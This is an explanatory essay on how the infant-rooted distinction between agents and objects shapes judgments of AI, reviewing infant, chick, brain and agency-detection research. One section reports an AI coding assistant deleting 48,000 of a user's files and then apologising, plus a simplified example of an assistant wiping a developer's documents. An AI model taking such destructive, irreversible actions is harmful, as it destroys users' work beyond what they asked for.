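# How the innate distinction between living agents and objects shapes human judgments of AI risk and trustworthiness

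## What is the difference between an agent and an object, and why is AI hard to place?

People sort things into agents, which act on goals of their own, and objects, which stay where they are until something moves them. They start doing this in infancy and continue throughout life. Artificial intelligence does not fit neatly into either category. A chatbot or a coding assistant is a manufactured product that runs on a company's computers, yet it answers questions, works towards goals and sometimes takes steps that nobody asked for. Some psychologists suspect that people sort AI in the same way they learned to sort other things in infancy, and that the result affects how much they trust and fear it, how they rate its answers and how tightly they want governments to regulate it.

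People are startled when a ball starts rolling across an empty room, but not when a person gets up from the couch and heads for the fridge. The psychologist Iris Berent uses this contrast in a Los Angeles Times op-ed, *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020). People look for a push or a slope to explain the ball's movement, and for a reason, such as hunger, to explain the person's.

The walker has a property that the ball lacks, which psychologists call animacy. Something has animacy if it is, or seems to be, a living thing that moves and acts by itself. Gelman, Durgin and Kaufman (1995), in *Distinguishing between animates and inanimates*, propose that two simple principles guide infants in telling the two kinds of thing apart. One, the "innards principle", is to treat certain natural things as having something inside that lets them move on their own. The other, the "external agent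 principle", is to look outside a thing for whatever set it moving. The principles don't specify what the something inside is, and children learn their own culture's answer.

Motion alone does not decide which principle applies. People can recognise an unfamiliar animal while it is standing still, and an agent and an object can move along the same path. Gelman and colleagues cite an experiment in which seven-month-old infants watched films of two objects, five and six feet tall, moving towards each other. In one film, the objects touched and then changed direction. In the other, they stopped short of each other and then changed direction. The infants looked longer at the film without contact, which researchers read as a sign that it went against the infants' expectations. When two people made the same movements, the infants showed no such preference.

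Results like this one led some psychologists to propose core knowledge, a small set of early, specialised systems for reasoning about objects, agents, number and space, which they hold to be innate. *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) gives three principles that infants expect objects to follow: an object holds together as it moves (cohesion), travels along a connected path (continuity), and affects another object only by touching it (contact). Infants expect agents to pursue goals efficiently, respond to one another and reciprocate. They can treat something without a face as an agent, but if it has a face, they also use its gaze.

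Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, now counts six core systems and describes them as automatic, unconscious and unaffected by explicit beliefs. She grants that agents, like objects, cannot pass through walls or teleport. But unlike objects, agents cause their own movements and choose actions based on what they perceive and value. Researchers still dispute how much of this understanding is innate, even after experiments with newborns and newly hatched chicks.

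People build everyday theories of physics, biology and psychology on top of these early systems. The entry on intuitive theories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes them as informal, usually incomplete, and formed without explicit instruction. Everyday physics covers pushing, supporting and colliding, and some of it is wrong. For example, many people think that a moving object carries a force inside it that gradually runs down. Everyday biology covers organs, illness and growth, and everyday psychology explains behaviour by beliefs and desires. People apply only physics to a ball, physics and biology to a tree, and all three to a dog. An observer can use physics to predict where the ball will stop, but predicting where the dog will go, or what might make it turn back, requires considering what the dog wants.

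### Where AI falls

Machines that move by themselves have been around for a long time, and people have a way to explain their movement. Gelman and Gottfried (1996), in *Children's Causal Explanations of Animate and Inanimate Motion*, note that adults explain a rabbit's hop by its brain and muscles, and a toy's movement by its batteries. Both causes are internal, but people can attribute a toy's movement to batteries and still see the toy as an object.

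AI is hard to place because it passes some of the tests for an agent and fails others. A chatbot responds to what a person writes, takes turns, and works towards a goal by a fairly direct route, all of which count as marks of an agent. But it has no body and no biological parts, and it usually does nothing until a user types something, which is closer to how objects behave. Unlike either a ball or a dog, a single model can also hold thousands of conversations at once in different data centres. Berent explains the difficulty by saying that people expect thought, life and self-directed action to come together, while devices such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner have only some of these.

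Language makes it especially tempting to see AI as an agent. Descartes thought that a machine might utter particular words in response to particular stimuli, but could never arrange words to suit the endless variety of situations that people can respond to. Until recently, experience supported this view. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that language models are among the first artifacts to produce long, novel and fitting text on almost any subject, which people had always taken to express somebody's beliefs and intentions.

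The word "agent" adds to the confusion because software companies use it for any program that carries out a task over many steps, whether or not people think it has a mind. Freire and colleagues suggest "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. This reasonably describes many current products, but it is unclear whether ordinary users can hold such a mixed category in mind. They might, since people often keep two contradictory theories about the same thing and use whichever suits the problem, according to the Open Encyclopedia's entry. For example, they may explain animal species by both fixed essences and natural selection.

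### Two dimensions of mind

People who see something as an agent still have to decide what kind of mind it has. Psychologists call judgments that something has mental capacities "mind perception", whether or not the judgments are correct. Researchers had generally assumed that people place minds on a single scale, from no mind to a full human mind. Gray, Gray and Wegner tested this assumption with an online survey in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007).

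The researchers presented thirteen characters: seven living humans, from a seven-week-old fetus to the respondent, along with a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot. Eighteen surveys each covered one mental capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain. Respondents compared the characters two at a time on a five-point scale, making 78 comparisons per survey. Six more surveys asked for personal judgments, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. About 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales behind many correlated ratings.

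The ratings formed two scales, experience and agency. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency, the perceived capacity to plan, reason and act, covered seven, including self-control, memory and planning. Respondents rated ordinary adults high on both. They gave the robot some agency but very little experience, a pattern that Theriault and Young (2014) describe as seeing a thing that can form goals but is less able to feel pain or fear. The dog scored lower than the adults but much higher than the robot on experience. Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience.

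The two scales also correlated with different moral judgments. Respondents thought a character would deserve more punishment for causing a death if they saw more agency in it (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience), and they expected to find harming it more painful if they saw more experience in it (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). People could therefore blame a robot that they see as having some agency but hardly any experience, without feeling much sympathy for it.

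The division between experience and agency is not entirely clean. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variance and agency for 8 per cent. According to the *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), consciousness belonged almost equally to both scales. The moral correlations rest on only thirteen characters, and the robot result rests on one machine, Kismet. Respondents knew Kismet from a picture and a short text, which described a "sociable" robot that answers people with "his own signals", including facial expressions and babbling. People could easily rate a system that writes fluent prose differently. Republicans saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did, but any single group difference is weak evidence, because the researchers made 234 such comparisons and found 23 significant differences, where chance alone would produce about a dozen.

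Spelke sees a possible link between these scales and how infants think. She proposes separate core systems for agents, who make things happen, and for social beings, who share attention and emotion. She suggests that the two systems compete for attention in infants, and perhaps in adults. If she is right, "agent" in the strict sense describes only one of the two kinds of being people may see in a chatbot that does their work and asks how they are feeling.

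### Anthropomorphism and the intentional stance

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, especially mental ones, to something that is not human. In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo include motivations, intentions and emotions among these characteristics, and stress that people anthropomorphise more in some circumstances than in others. Anthropomorphising something is different from seeing it as animate. People can recognise that an earthworm is animate without attributing human feelings to it. A driver who pleads with a stalled car is anthropomorphising it but does not think it is alive.

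The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways a player could predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the player would trace the electrical energy through the machine until it printed a reply. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables to do it in practice, and people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns ("it isn't plugged in"). From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the player would treat the machine as having goals and information about the board, and work out the most rational move.

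By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was the only practical one left. Taking that stance means predicting that the machine will pick the best move. The prediction fails if the machine malfunctions or is poorly designed and picks a worse one.

Dennett claims only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer yields good predictions, not that it really has them. He calls the decision to ascribe them "pragmatic" and "not intrinsically right or wrong". The same person can take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the hardware. So a chess player who thinks "it wants my queen" may not be mistaking the computer for a living thing or crediting it with human feelings. Dennett calls the method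 a sort of anthropomorphising, but an innocent one, because it carries over only rationality, perception and action from people to the machine.

### A coding assistant deletes a user's files

In September 2026 an AI coding assistant deleted 48,000 of a user's files. The headline of Fadilpašić's (2026) *'I broke something'* described the agent deleting the files and then apologising. The headline of SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributed the deletion to a technical fault. Some reports combine both kinds of description. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, about another case, calls the program a tool and also quotes its reply, "Sorry, typo".

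In a simplified example, a developer asks an AI assistant to empty a temporary folder. The folder contains a junction, a Windows link that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside it. The assistant's delete command follows the link and wipes the developer's documents, and the assistant then writes that it is sorry. People who take the tool view treat the assistant as an object that does only what its makers or users make it do, while those who take the agent view treat it as something that acts on its own goals.

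| | Tool view | Agent view |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The command handled a link as if it were an ordinary folder. | The assistant was careless, or put finishing the job ahead of the files. |
| Blame | The company that built it, or the user who gave it permission to delete. | The assistant, at least in part. |
| Chance of a repeat | High whenever a similar link turns up, low otherwise. | It depends on the assistant's character. A careless one will slip up in other tasks too; a sorry one may take more care. |
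| Remedy | Correct the command, restrict permissions, keep backups. | Reprimand it, give it stricter instructions, supervise it or stop relying on it. |

The two views differ most over the apology. Someone who sees the assistant as an agent takes the apology as evidence of regret, and so as a reason to expect better behaviour, while someone who sees it as a tool takes the apology as more text from the same program. If the assistant starts its next session with no record of what happened, a developer who felt reassured by the apology has made a serious mistake.

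But the tool view can also mislead. Suppose the company fixes the handling of junctions and the developer stops worrying. An assistant that composes its own commands may clear the next folder in a different way and destroy the same documents. A person who asked what the assistant was trying to achieve, and what it knew about the folder, would be more likely to predict this. Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance, and a person can take it without believing that the assistant feels regret.

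### The hypothesis in five claims

The idea that an innate distinction between agents and objects distorts people's judgments of AI breaks down into a chain of five claims:

1. People are born with a system that sorts things into agents and objects.
2. AI systems trigger it.
3. Once people have put an AI system in one of the categories, they infer a whole package of further things about it, like those in a column of the table above.
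4. These inferences change how far people trust the system and how dangerous they think it is.
5. The change takes their judgments away from what the evidence about the system warrants.

Each link needs its own evidence. Experiments on newborns can support innateness, but they cannot show that a chatbot activates the same system in an adult. A survey in which people call a chatbot intelligent does not show that this makes them trust it more. It is easy to slide from one claim to the next, as Berent arguably does when she traces the fear of an AI takeover to a principle of human nature, but each added claim makes it less likely that all of them are true. If each of the five had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third.

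Some parts of the argument could also be wrong without weakening it much. If children learned to sort agents from objects in their first year, rather than being born doing it, the habit could still shape how adults judge AI. The argument depends more on the claim that the habit distorts those judgments, which psychology alone cannot establish. To show that the developer now fears the assistant too much or too little, someone has to measure how often the assistant deletes the wrong files.

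## Is the distinction innate?

Here, a trait is innate if it develops without experience from which it could be learned. An innate trait can appear late, as adult teeth do, and can improve with practice. Showing that the distinction between agents and objects is innate therefore requires ruling out learning, which is hard because babies learn from birth.

Psychologists disagree about how much of the distinction between agents and objects is innate. *Newborns' sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception* (Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues, 2021) describes three positions. In Spelke's core knowledge theory, babies are born with separate systems for reasoning about agents and about objects. Other psychologists think that babies begin with only general learning abilities and gradually learn which kinds of things move by themselves. According to a third theory, cue-based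 bootstrapping, babies are born paying attention to certain simple kinds of movement, which helps them find agents and learn about them, and they develop the concept of an agent later.

If a newborn looks longer at a ball that starts rolling by itself, this counts against the pure learning theory but fits the other two equally well. To decide between those two, researchers would need to know whether the baby expects anything of the ball.

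### Newborns

*Visual cues of motion that trigger animacy perception at birth* (Di Giorgio, Lunghi et al., 2016) tested whether newborns notice when something moves by itself. In the set-up described in Lunghi's thesis, 12 babies, about 40 hours old on average, saw two films side by side. In one, a grey disc stayed still for half a second and then moved off. In the other, the disc came out from behind a screen already moving, so the babies could not see what had set it going. Ten of the 12 preferred the self-starting disc, and on average the babies watched it for 42 seconds, compared with 34 for the other.

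In another experiment, newborns watched films of a disc that turned back either by itself or after touching a barrier, and they showed no preference. Babies who had grown used to one film then looked longer at the other, so they could tell the two apart.

In the four 2021 experiments, 48 newborns could look at either an object that changed speed or one that did not. They had no preference when the object sped up once, slowed down once, or slowed down and then sped up. But 11 of 13 preferred an object that sped up and then slowed down, although only slightly, giving it 55 per cent of their looking time. Adults also find this sequence more lifelike than the reverse, which makes the result easier to believe. Taken alone, it is still weak evidence, because if newborns had no preferences, about one in eight sets of four experiments would produce a result this strong by chance.

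Newborns also respond to more complex movement. When adults see a few points of light fixed to a walking person's joints, they immediately recognize that someone is walking. According to *I like the way you move*, a review by Lunghi and Di Giorgio (2024), three-day-old babies prefer such displays to dots that move at random or as a rigid block. But for single moving objects, the reviewers knew of only two newborn studies, their own from 2016 and 2021. Both took place in Padua and together included fewer than a hundred babies.

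These babies also had some experience of the world. Those in the speed experiments were between 12 hours and nearly six days old, so all of them had probably seen people move. Few psychologists would expect a baby to learn much about self-propulsion in that time, but the experiments cannot rule it out.

### Chicks hatched in darkness

Researchers can use chicks to test whether a visual preference is innate. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* (Lemaire and Vallortigara, 2022) explains that a chick hatches ready to explore and looks for something to follow, normally its mother. Experimenters can hatch it in complete darkness and choose the first moving thing it sees. If it then walks towards one display and not another, it cannot have learned that preference by looking. The same experiment would not work with human babies, because nobody could raise them in the dark and newborns cannot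 walk.

Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, tested 765 chicks hatched in the dark, once each. Each chick spent six minutes in a short runway with a screen at each end. The chicks spent more time near 13 points of light that moved like a walking hen than near points that moved at random or rotated as a rigid object. But they liked a walking cat just as much as the hen. They also liked a "scrambled hen", in which each point kept its own movement but started from the wrong place, so that people no longer saw a hen.

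So the chicks were not recognising their own species, or even telling a mother from a predator. The researchers think the preference only directs the chick towards the right broad class of things, and that the chick learns the rest. This usually works because the first walking animal a chick meets is far more likely to be a hen than a cat.

Other experiments tested one cue at a time. In *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks*, Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara found that inexperienced chicks prefer an object that moves by itself to one that moves because something hit it. In *A spontaneous gravity prior*, Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023) showed chicks a red circle rising on one screen and an identical circle falling on another. Things that are not alive rarely rise by themselves, so upward movement is a good sign of an animal. The median chick spent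 about 60 per cent of its time near the rising circle when the circles accelerated, and 63 per cent when they moved at a constant speed. The chicks also strongly preferred the falling circle to a blank screen, which shows that they were not avoiding it.

Chicks also approach faces and heads before they have seen any. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* describes experiments in which inexperienced chicks approached the stuffed heads of hens but were equally drawn to stuffed ducks and polecats.

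Some of these findings are better supported than others. Lemaire and Vallortigara report that two later studies replicated the preference for objects that change speed. In *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, the researchers expected chicks to prefer an object that kept its front facing forwards, but females preferred one that did not, and males had no preference. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024), in *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, found that female chicks prefer two hens facing each other to two hens back to back, but males do not.

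Upward movement may matter more to chickens than to other birds. In *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion*, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2026) recorded 213 neurons in week-old chicks. Forty responded differently to upward and downward movement, 31 of them more strongly to upward movement. Earlier researchers had found a bias towards downward movement in pigeons, crows and owls. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that the difference may be because chickens live on the ground, or because the other birds were adults with more experience. They also concede that their chicks could have learned something in a week.

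Chicks therefore show that a vertebrate brain can favour signs of life before it has seen anything. It takes a further inference to say the same of human brains, and the review *Filial Imprinting* warns against naive comparisons between species so far apart. Monkeys are closer relatives of humans, and *Face processing in animal models* reports that Japanese macaques that spent their first months without seeing a face still preferred faces, human or monkey, when they first saw them. They then came to prefer whichever kind they saw most. Human newborns share several of the chicks' preferences, including the one for self-starting objects. It seems more likely that humans and chicks inherited these preferences from a common ancestor than that human babies happened to learn the same ones within two days of birth.

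### What infants expect in their first year

Infants can look at something for longer without understanding it, but older infants seem to have expectations about what agents and objects will do. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) reviews the evidence that infants see actions as having goals. In one experiment, three-month-olds watched a box repeatedly move by itself towards a cone. When the box later approached a new object instead, the infants became more interested, as though its goal had changed. By five months, infants respond similarly to a reaching hand.

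Infants also expect agents to be efficient. Researchers show them a shape that goes around a wall to reach another shape, then remove the wall. The infants now expect the shape to go straight to its goal and are surprised if it repeats the detour, so they have learned more than the path it takes.

By seven months, infants are surprised when objects start moving on their own, but not when people do, according to earlier work that Hofrichter, Siddiqui and colleagues (2021) summarise in *Early Attention to Animacy*. Kominsky (2022) notes in *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* that infants readily accept an object's movement if a hand stays in contact with it throughout. Hofrichter and colleagues also cite a study in which 18-month-olds were six times more likely to complete an action when a human had modelled it than when a robot had.

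Hofrichter and colleagues tested whether 11-month-olds notice changes to animate things more easily than changes to inanimate ones. They showed infants a photograph until they lost interest, then the same photograph with one thing missing, such as a lion or a tree. The 26 infants they analysed showed renewed interest in 28 per cent of trials where a person or animal was missing and 14 per cent of trials where something else was. Familiarity is unlikely to explain the difference, since these infants had probably seen more cups and televisions than lions. But the two kinds of change came from different photographs, and half of the people and animals appeared in mid-movement, so the researchers could not be sure that animacy was the cause.

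These experiments come closer than the newborn and chick studies to testing for a concept of an agent, because they measure what infants expect. But infants of this age have spent months watching people and things, so they could have learned those expectations. The chick experiments rule out learning but measure only what a chick approaches. Spelke's theory is that babies are born with a system for reasoning about agents, as well as a tendency to notice them. Testing that theory requires measuring expectations and ruling out learning in the same experiment, which no experiment described here does.

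### Evidence from the brain

Brain scans can reveal distinctions that infants do not yet show in their behaviour. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned awake infants while they looked at pictures from 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees and shopping carts. They obtained usable data from 101 two-month-olds, 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults. They tested whether pictures from the same group, animate or inanimate, produced similar patterns of brain activity, after controlling for size, colour, elongation and compactness.

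Infants' brain patterns already reflected the distinction at two months. The correlation between brain patterns and a simple animate-inanimate division was 0.20 at that age, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Earlier studies of where infants look had found the distinction only from about ten months of age.

The experiment classed trees as inanimate, although they are alive, and a rubber duck as animate, because in every age group the brain responded to the duck much as it did to the animals. At two months, this part of the brain therefore seems to pick out things that look like animals, whether or not they can act.

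The researchers leave open whether the infants had learned the distinction in two months or had it from birth. They found that an artificial neural network trained on images matched the infants' brain patterns better than an untrained one, even when it had learned without labels. Ordinary visual experience could therefore, in principle, teach the categories. But two-month-olds see poorly, which makes it harder to believe that they learned everything from what they saw.

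Adults with brain damage provide a different kind of evidence, and *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* describes the classic cases. Warrington and Shallice studied four patients with a viral brain infection who had great difficulty identifying living things, such as a spider or a duck, but did better with objects such as an umbrella. Warrington and McCarthy later reported two stroke patients with the opposite pattern. If living things were simply harder to identify, that would explain only the first pattern, so the brain probably handles the two kinds of knowledge at least partly separately.

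According to *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming*, Caramazza and Shelton (1998) explained this by proposing that natural selection produced specialised mechanisms for categories that mattered for survival. Warrington and Shallice had proposed that people tell living things apart mainly by how they look, and manufactured things mainly by what they are for. Damage to the brain's store of visual knowledge would then affect knowledge of animals most, even without an innate category of animals. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* concludes that theories based on sensory and motor experience can also account for the patients' problems, although it acknowledges arguments against these theories.

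These cases are weaker evidence for innateness than they first appear. A stroke can also take away a person's ability to read while leaving speech intact, and nobody is born with a system for reading, because writing is only about five thousand years old. So years of learning can evidently give a skill its own place in the brain. Warrington and Shallice's patients also had trouble with foods, which are not agents, so their impairment was not specific to agents.

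### How reliable are the infant studies?

Most of the evidence on infants depends on how long they look at things. Infants sometimes look longer at what is familiar and sometimes at what is new, and *ManyBabies 5*, the plan for a large study by many laboratories, describes the causes of these preferences as poorly understood. A long look may mean surprise, interest or recognition, and researchers often choose between these interpretations after seeing the result.

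Some well-known findings have also failed to replicate. In one experiment, infants watched a character try to climb a hill while a second character helped and a third got in the way. Infants tended to choose the helper, which led many psychologists to think that babies judge others' behaviour before they can talk. Laboratories in the ManyBabies project repeated the experiment together, and *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports evidence against the preference. The preference may be weaker than earlier studies suggested, develop later, or not exist.

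PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates* points out that several earlier replications had succeeded and that ManyBabies changed how infants saw the show. Small details can matter, since one earlier failure seemed to come from characters whose eyes pointed the wrong way. But if the effect disappears this easily, it is poor evidence for a robust innate ability.

The failed replication is not direct evidence against the finding that infants distinguish agents from objects, because an infant could see that all three characters have goals and not care which one was helpful. But it is a reason to be cautious about the newborn experiments, which used about a dozen babies each and have not been tested on anything like the replication's scale.

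### What language models learn from text

People have sometimes argued that categories such as "human" and "artifact" must be innate. Language models can be used to test part of this argument because they start with no knowledge of animals or tools and learn from text. In *John and the hammer broke the vase*, Biró asked generative AI systems to draw sentences such as "The hammer broke the vase". By default, they drew the hammer as a tool rather than as a character who breaks things. Biró concludes that if a system can learn the distinction from data, there is less reason to think it is innate in people.

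*When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023) found that language models treat typical animate and inanimate things much as people do. When a story describes a peanut in love, the models can also start treating the peanut as animate, though less fully than human readers do.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, gave four fairly small models pairs of unfinished sentences. "The bridge was inspected by the" should end with a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should end with something like a storm. A model passed a pair if it favoured people for the first sentence and inanimate things for the second. The models passed 45 to 50 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also found the internal connections that produced this behaviour, but these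 worked only partly on other animacy tasks, so the models had learned a usable distinction but not one general system for it.

These results show that the distinction can be learned, which removes one argument for innateness, but they do not show that children learn it. The models learned from far more language than any child hears, and the people who wrote the text already distinguished agents, such as engineers, from inanimate causes, such as storms. Text also cannot explain why newborns prefer a self-starting disc, or how a chick behaves a few hours after hatching in the dark.

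### Would an innate system apply to software?

The evidence best supports the middle theory, cue-based bootstrapping. Chicks, and very probably humans, start life with a tendency to look at signs of animals: faces, limbs that move like an animal's, and objects that start moving or change speed by themselves. By the end of their first year, infants expect agents to have goals and pursue them efficiently. Researchers don't yet know how much of this expectation is innate.

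None of the early signs applies well to a chatbot. A robot vacuum cleaner starts and stops by itself, so it might attract a newborn's attention. A chatbot on a phone doesn't move, has no limbs and often has no face. If adults see it as an agent, they are probably responding to something else, such as its apparent goals, its use of language or the way it answers them.

An innate system could still apply to things that did not exist when it evolved. Infants' brains respond to a rubber duck as if it were an animal, and three-month-olds seem to treat a box as having goals. If people were born with a concept of an agent as anything that pursues goals, that concept might well cover a program that books flights. But researchers have not shown that people are born with a concept this abstract, and the infants who seemed to see goals were always watching something move.

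## Are people biased toward seeing agents everywhere?

Many writers explain people's reactions to chatbots by agency over-detection, a general bias toward seeing agents where there are none. They attribute this bias to the danger that missing a real agent posed to our ancestors. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, argue that it may help explain why people see minds in chatbots, and worry that students who do so will trust false answers. Bracanović (2026), in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, argues that AI ethicists treat too many developments as urgent moral problems, and uses the same bias to explain why.

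Neither paper tests the idea on AI. Bracanović acknowledges that no study has examined whether AI ethicists over-detect agents, and relies on circumstantial evidence, such as the ethicists' habit of describing AI in terms of beliefs and intentions. But people can use such language without mistaking the machine for a living thing, as Dennett's chess player does. The explanation also works only if people have the bias, which psychologists have studied mainly in connection with religion.

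### Why the bias might have evolved

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed in 1980 that religion grew out of a habit of mistaking lifeless things for human-like agents. *Predictive coding in agency detection* (Andersen, 2017) describes Guthrie's view of perception as a bet on the possibility that matters most, "the burglar, not the wind". In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett extended the idea from humans to agents in general, including predators and prey, and the supposed mechanism became known as the hyperactive agency detection device. Guthrie thinks people apply human-like models about equally in all situations, whereas Barrett expects more false alarms when people are hunting or feel they may be hunted.

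Suppose someone walking through long grass hears a rustle that could be a lion or the wind. Let p be the chance that it is a lion. Ignoring the rustle is a mistake if there is a lion (a miss), and running away is a mistake if there isn't (a false alarm). Running is the better choice when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, this holds whenever p is greater than 1/101, or about 1 per cent. At 2 per cent, ignoring the rustle has an expected harm of 2 (0.02 × 100), compared with 0.98 (0.98 × 1) for running. Someone who runs from every rustle will be wrong 49 times out of 50 and still do better than someone who ignores them all. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the same reasoning to pain, vomiting and anxiety, which also cause many minor false alarms and prevent a few disasters.

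The threshold depends on how harmful misses and false alarms were, which is hard to estimate for prehistoric life. If a miss were only ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 9 per cent. False alarms may also have done more harm than wasting a little energy. Andersen asks how people could detect so many non-existent agents and still coordinate well enough to hunt large animals.

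The argument also has a gap, because the calculation shows what people should do, not what they should believe. The walker can run while thinking the noise was probably the wind, and will be just as safe as someone convinced there is a lion. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, add that running away does not require thinking about the lion's mind. So even if people detected too many agents, this would not explain why they attribute thoughts and feelings to a chatbot.

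### Do people lean toward "yes"?

When it is hard to tell whether an agent is present, even unbiased people will sometimes see one that isn't there. Researchers therefore compare these false alarms with misses, in which people fail to see an agent that is there. If half of the trials contain an agent and people make more false alarms than misses, they are biased toward saying an agent is present.

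*The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) reports six experiments that made this comparison with 233 people, most of them students. In four experiments, participants watched two-second films of moving dots and judged whether 12 of the dots formed a walking person, a task made harder by up to 192 other dots. The researchers tried to frighten participants with pictures of snakes and knives, or with unsettling classical music. In another experiment, participants listened for a voice in white noise while exploring a dark basement or a desert in virtual reality.

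Threat did not significantly increase false detections in any of these experiments. Across all six, participants reported an agent in 26 per cent of the trials that had none, but in the five experiments with walkers or voices, they leaned toward answering "no". The basement frightened people more than the pictures or music did, yet they were no more inclined to hear voices there than in the desert.

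The remaining experiment is closer to how people judge AI, because participants could see the moving shapes and only had to judge whether the movement was intentional. They judged it intentional in 96 per cent of films in which the shapes pursued goals, such as chasing each other, 55 per cent of films with random movement, and 10 per cent of films in which the shapes simply bounced off each other and the walls. Overall, they leaned slightly toward seeing intentions, whether or not the music was threatening. But the "random" shapes never touched each other, which could easily look like deliberate avoidance.

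Maij and colleagues concede that their threats, such as pictures of snakes, may have been too weak or too unrelated to the task of detecting a person made of dots. In *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) therefore made the agents themselves the threat. They told one group of participants that the beings living in a foggy virtual forest were hostile, and the other group that the beings were neutral. They analysed data from 199 people, who each spent five minutes in the forest and pressed a button whenever they noticed a being, although none were there.

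The group that expected hostile beings reported 4.89 of them on average, compared with 3.08 in the other group. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060), but the researchers could not rule out an effect large enough to matter. More anxious participants reported more beings, but they rated their anxiety after leaving the forest, so imagining the beings may have made them anxious. Szymanek and colleagues also cite two earlier sets of experiments in which threat did increase false detections, so the question remains open.

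Researchers have also tested whether people see more agents when they feel they lack control. *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (2008) reported six experiments in which people who lacked control were more likely to see images in noise and to perceive conspiracies. Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven studies, including two on agent detection, and found evidence that losing control has no such effect. They also reanalysed the earlier research and found strong signs of publication bias, meaning that positive results were more likely to be published. However, they doubt that the usual method, asking people to recall events from their lives, changes how much in control people feel, which makes their own results less decisive. Maij and colleagues' virtual basement did make people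 feel less in control, but it did not make them hear more voices.

Willard and Russell-Wilks conclude that nearly 30 years of research have produced no evidence for the hyperactive device. In a 2024 defence of the device, Atkinson argues that critics have confused the claim that it gave rise to religion with the claim that it sustains existing beliefs. Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that both claims require people to over-detect agents. Given the shapes experiment and the results on threat, "no evidence" is a little too strong, but a general bias toward seeing agents seems unlikely.

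### Expectations

Andersen would replace the device with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense and uses its errors to improve the predictions. How likely an agent seems depends on how much the person expected one and how well an agent would explain what the person sees or hears:

odds of an agent = odds expected beforehand × (how well an agent explains the evidence ÷ how well the alternative does)

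In thick fog, a dark shape may fit a person and a tree stump equally well. The fraction in brackets is then 1, so what people think they see depends only on what they expected. Andersen gives the example of bumping a shoe against something in the dark, which will feel like a snake in a snake pit and like a stone in a quarry.

If this is right, people should imagine objects as readily as they imagine agents. Andersen suggests testing this by asking people to look for tumbleweed in a virtual landscape that has none. They should report seeing it more often in fog, which an agent detector would not explain. Reinecke and colleagues cite a similar result involving letters, which are not agents. When researchers suggested that images of pure noise might contain letters or faces, people reported seeing them over a third of the time.

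Reinecke and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Andersen and others sent people into an empty virtual forest and told them they had either a 5 or a 95 per cent chance of meeting another being. People detected more beings when they expected to meet one and when the forest was misty.

Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, tested whether expectations affect how often people report seeing the walking figure made of dots. They split 74 people into two groups and told one that 75 per cent of the films would contain a walker and the other that 25 per cent would, when the true share was 50 per cent. The group that expected more walkers reported them more often, and the gap between the groups was about twice as large with the most distracting dots as with the fewest. However, extra dots made people more inclined overall to say there was no walker. An oversensitive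 detector would have made them more inclined to report one. Expectations cannot be the whole explanation either, because they should have pushed the two groups in opposite directions.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about whether expectations changed what people saw. Anyone who believes that 75 per cent of the films contain a walker should guess yes when unsure, even if they see only dots.

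### Minds as explanations

People often attribute minds to things that look nothing like an agent, such as the weather. Willard and Russell-Wilks therefore think that people usually do this when they want to know why something important happened and can't find a simpler cause. People then turn to thoughts and desires because these are familiar. This takes effort, unlike seeing a face in a cloud, which is an illusion that the brain corrects in about a quarter of a second.

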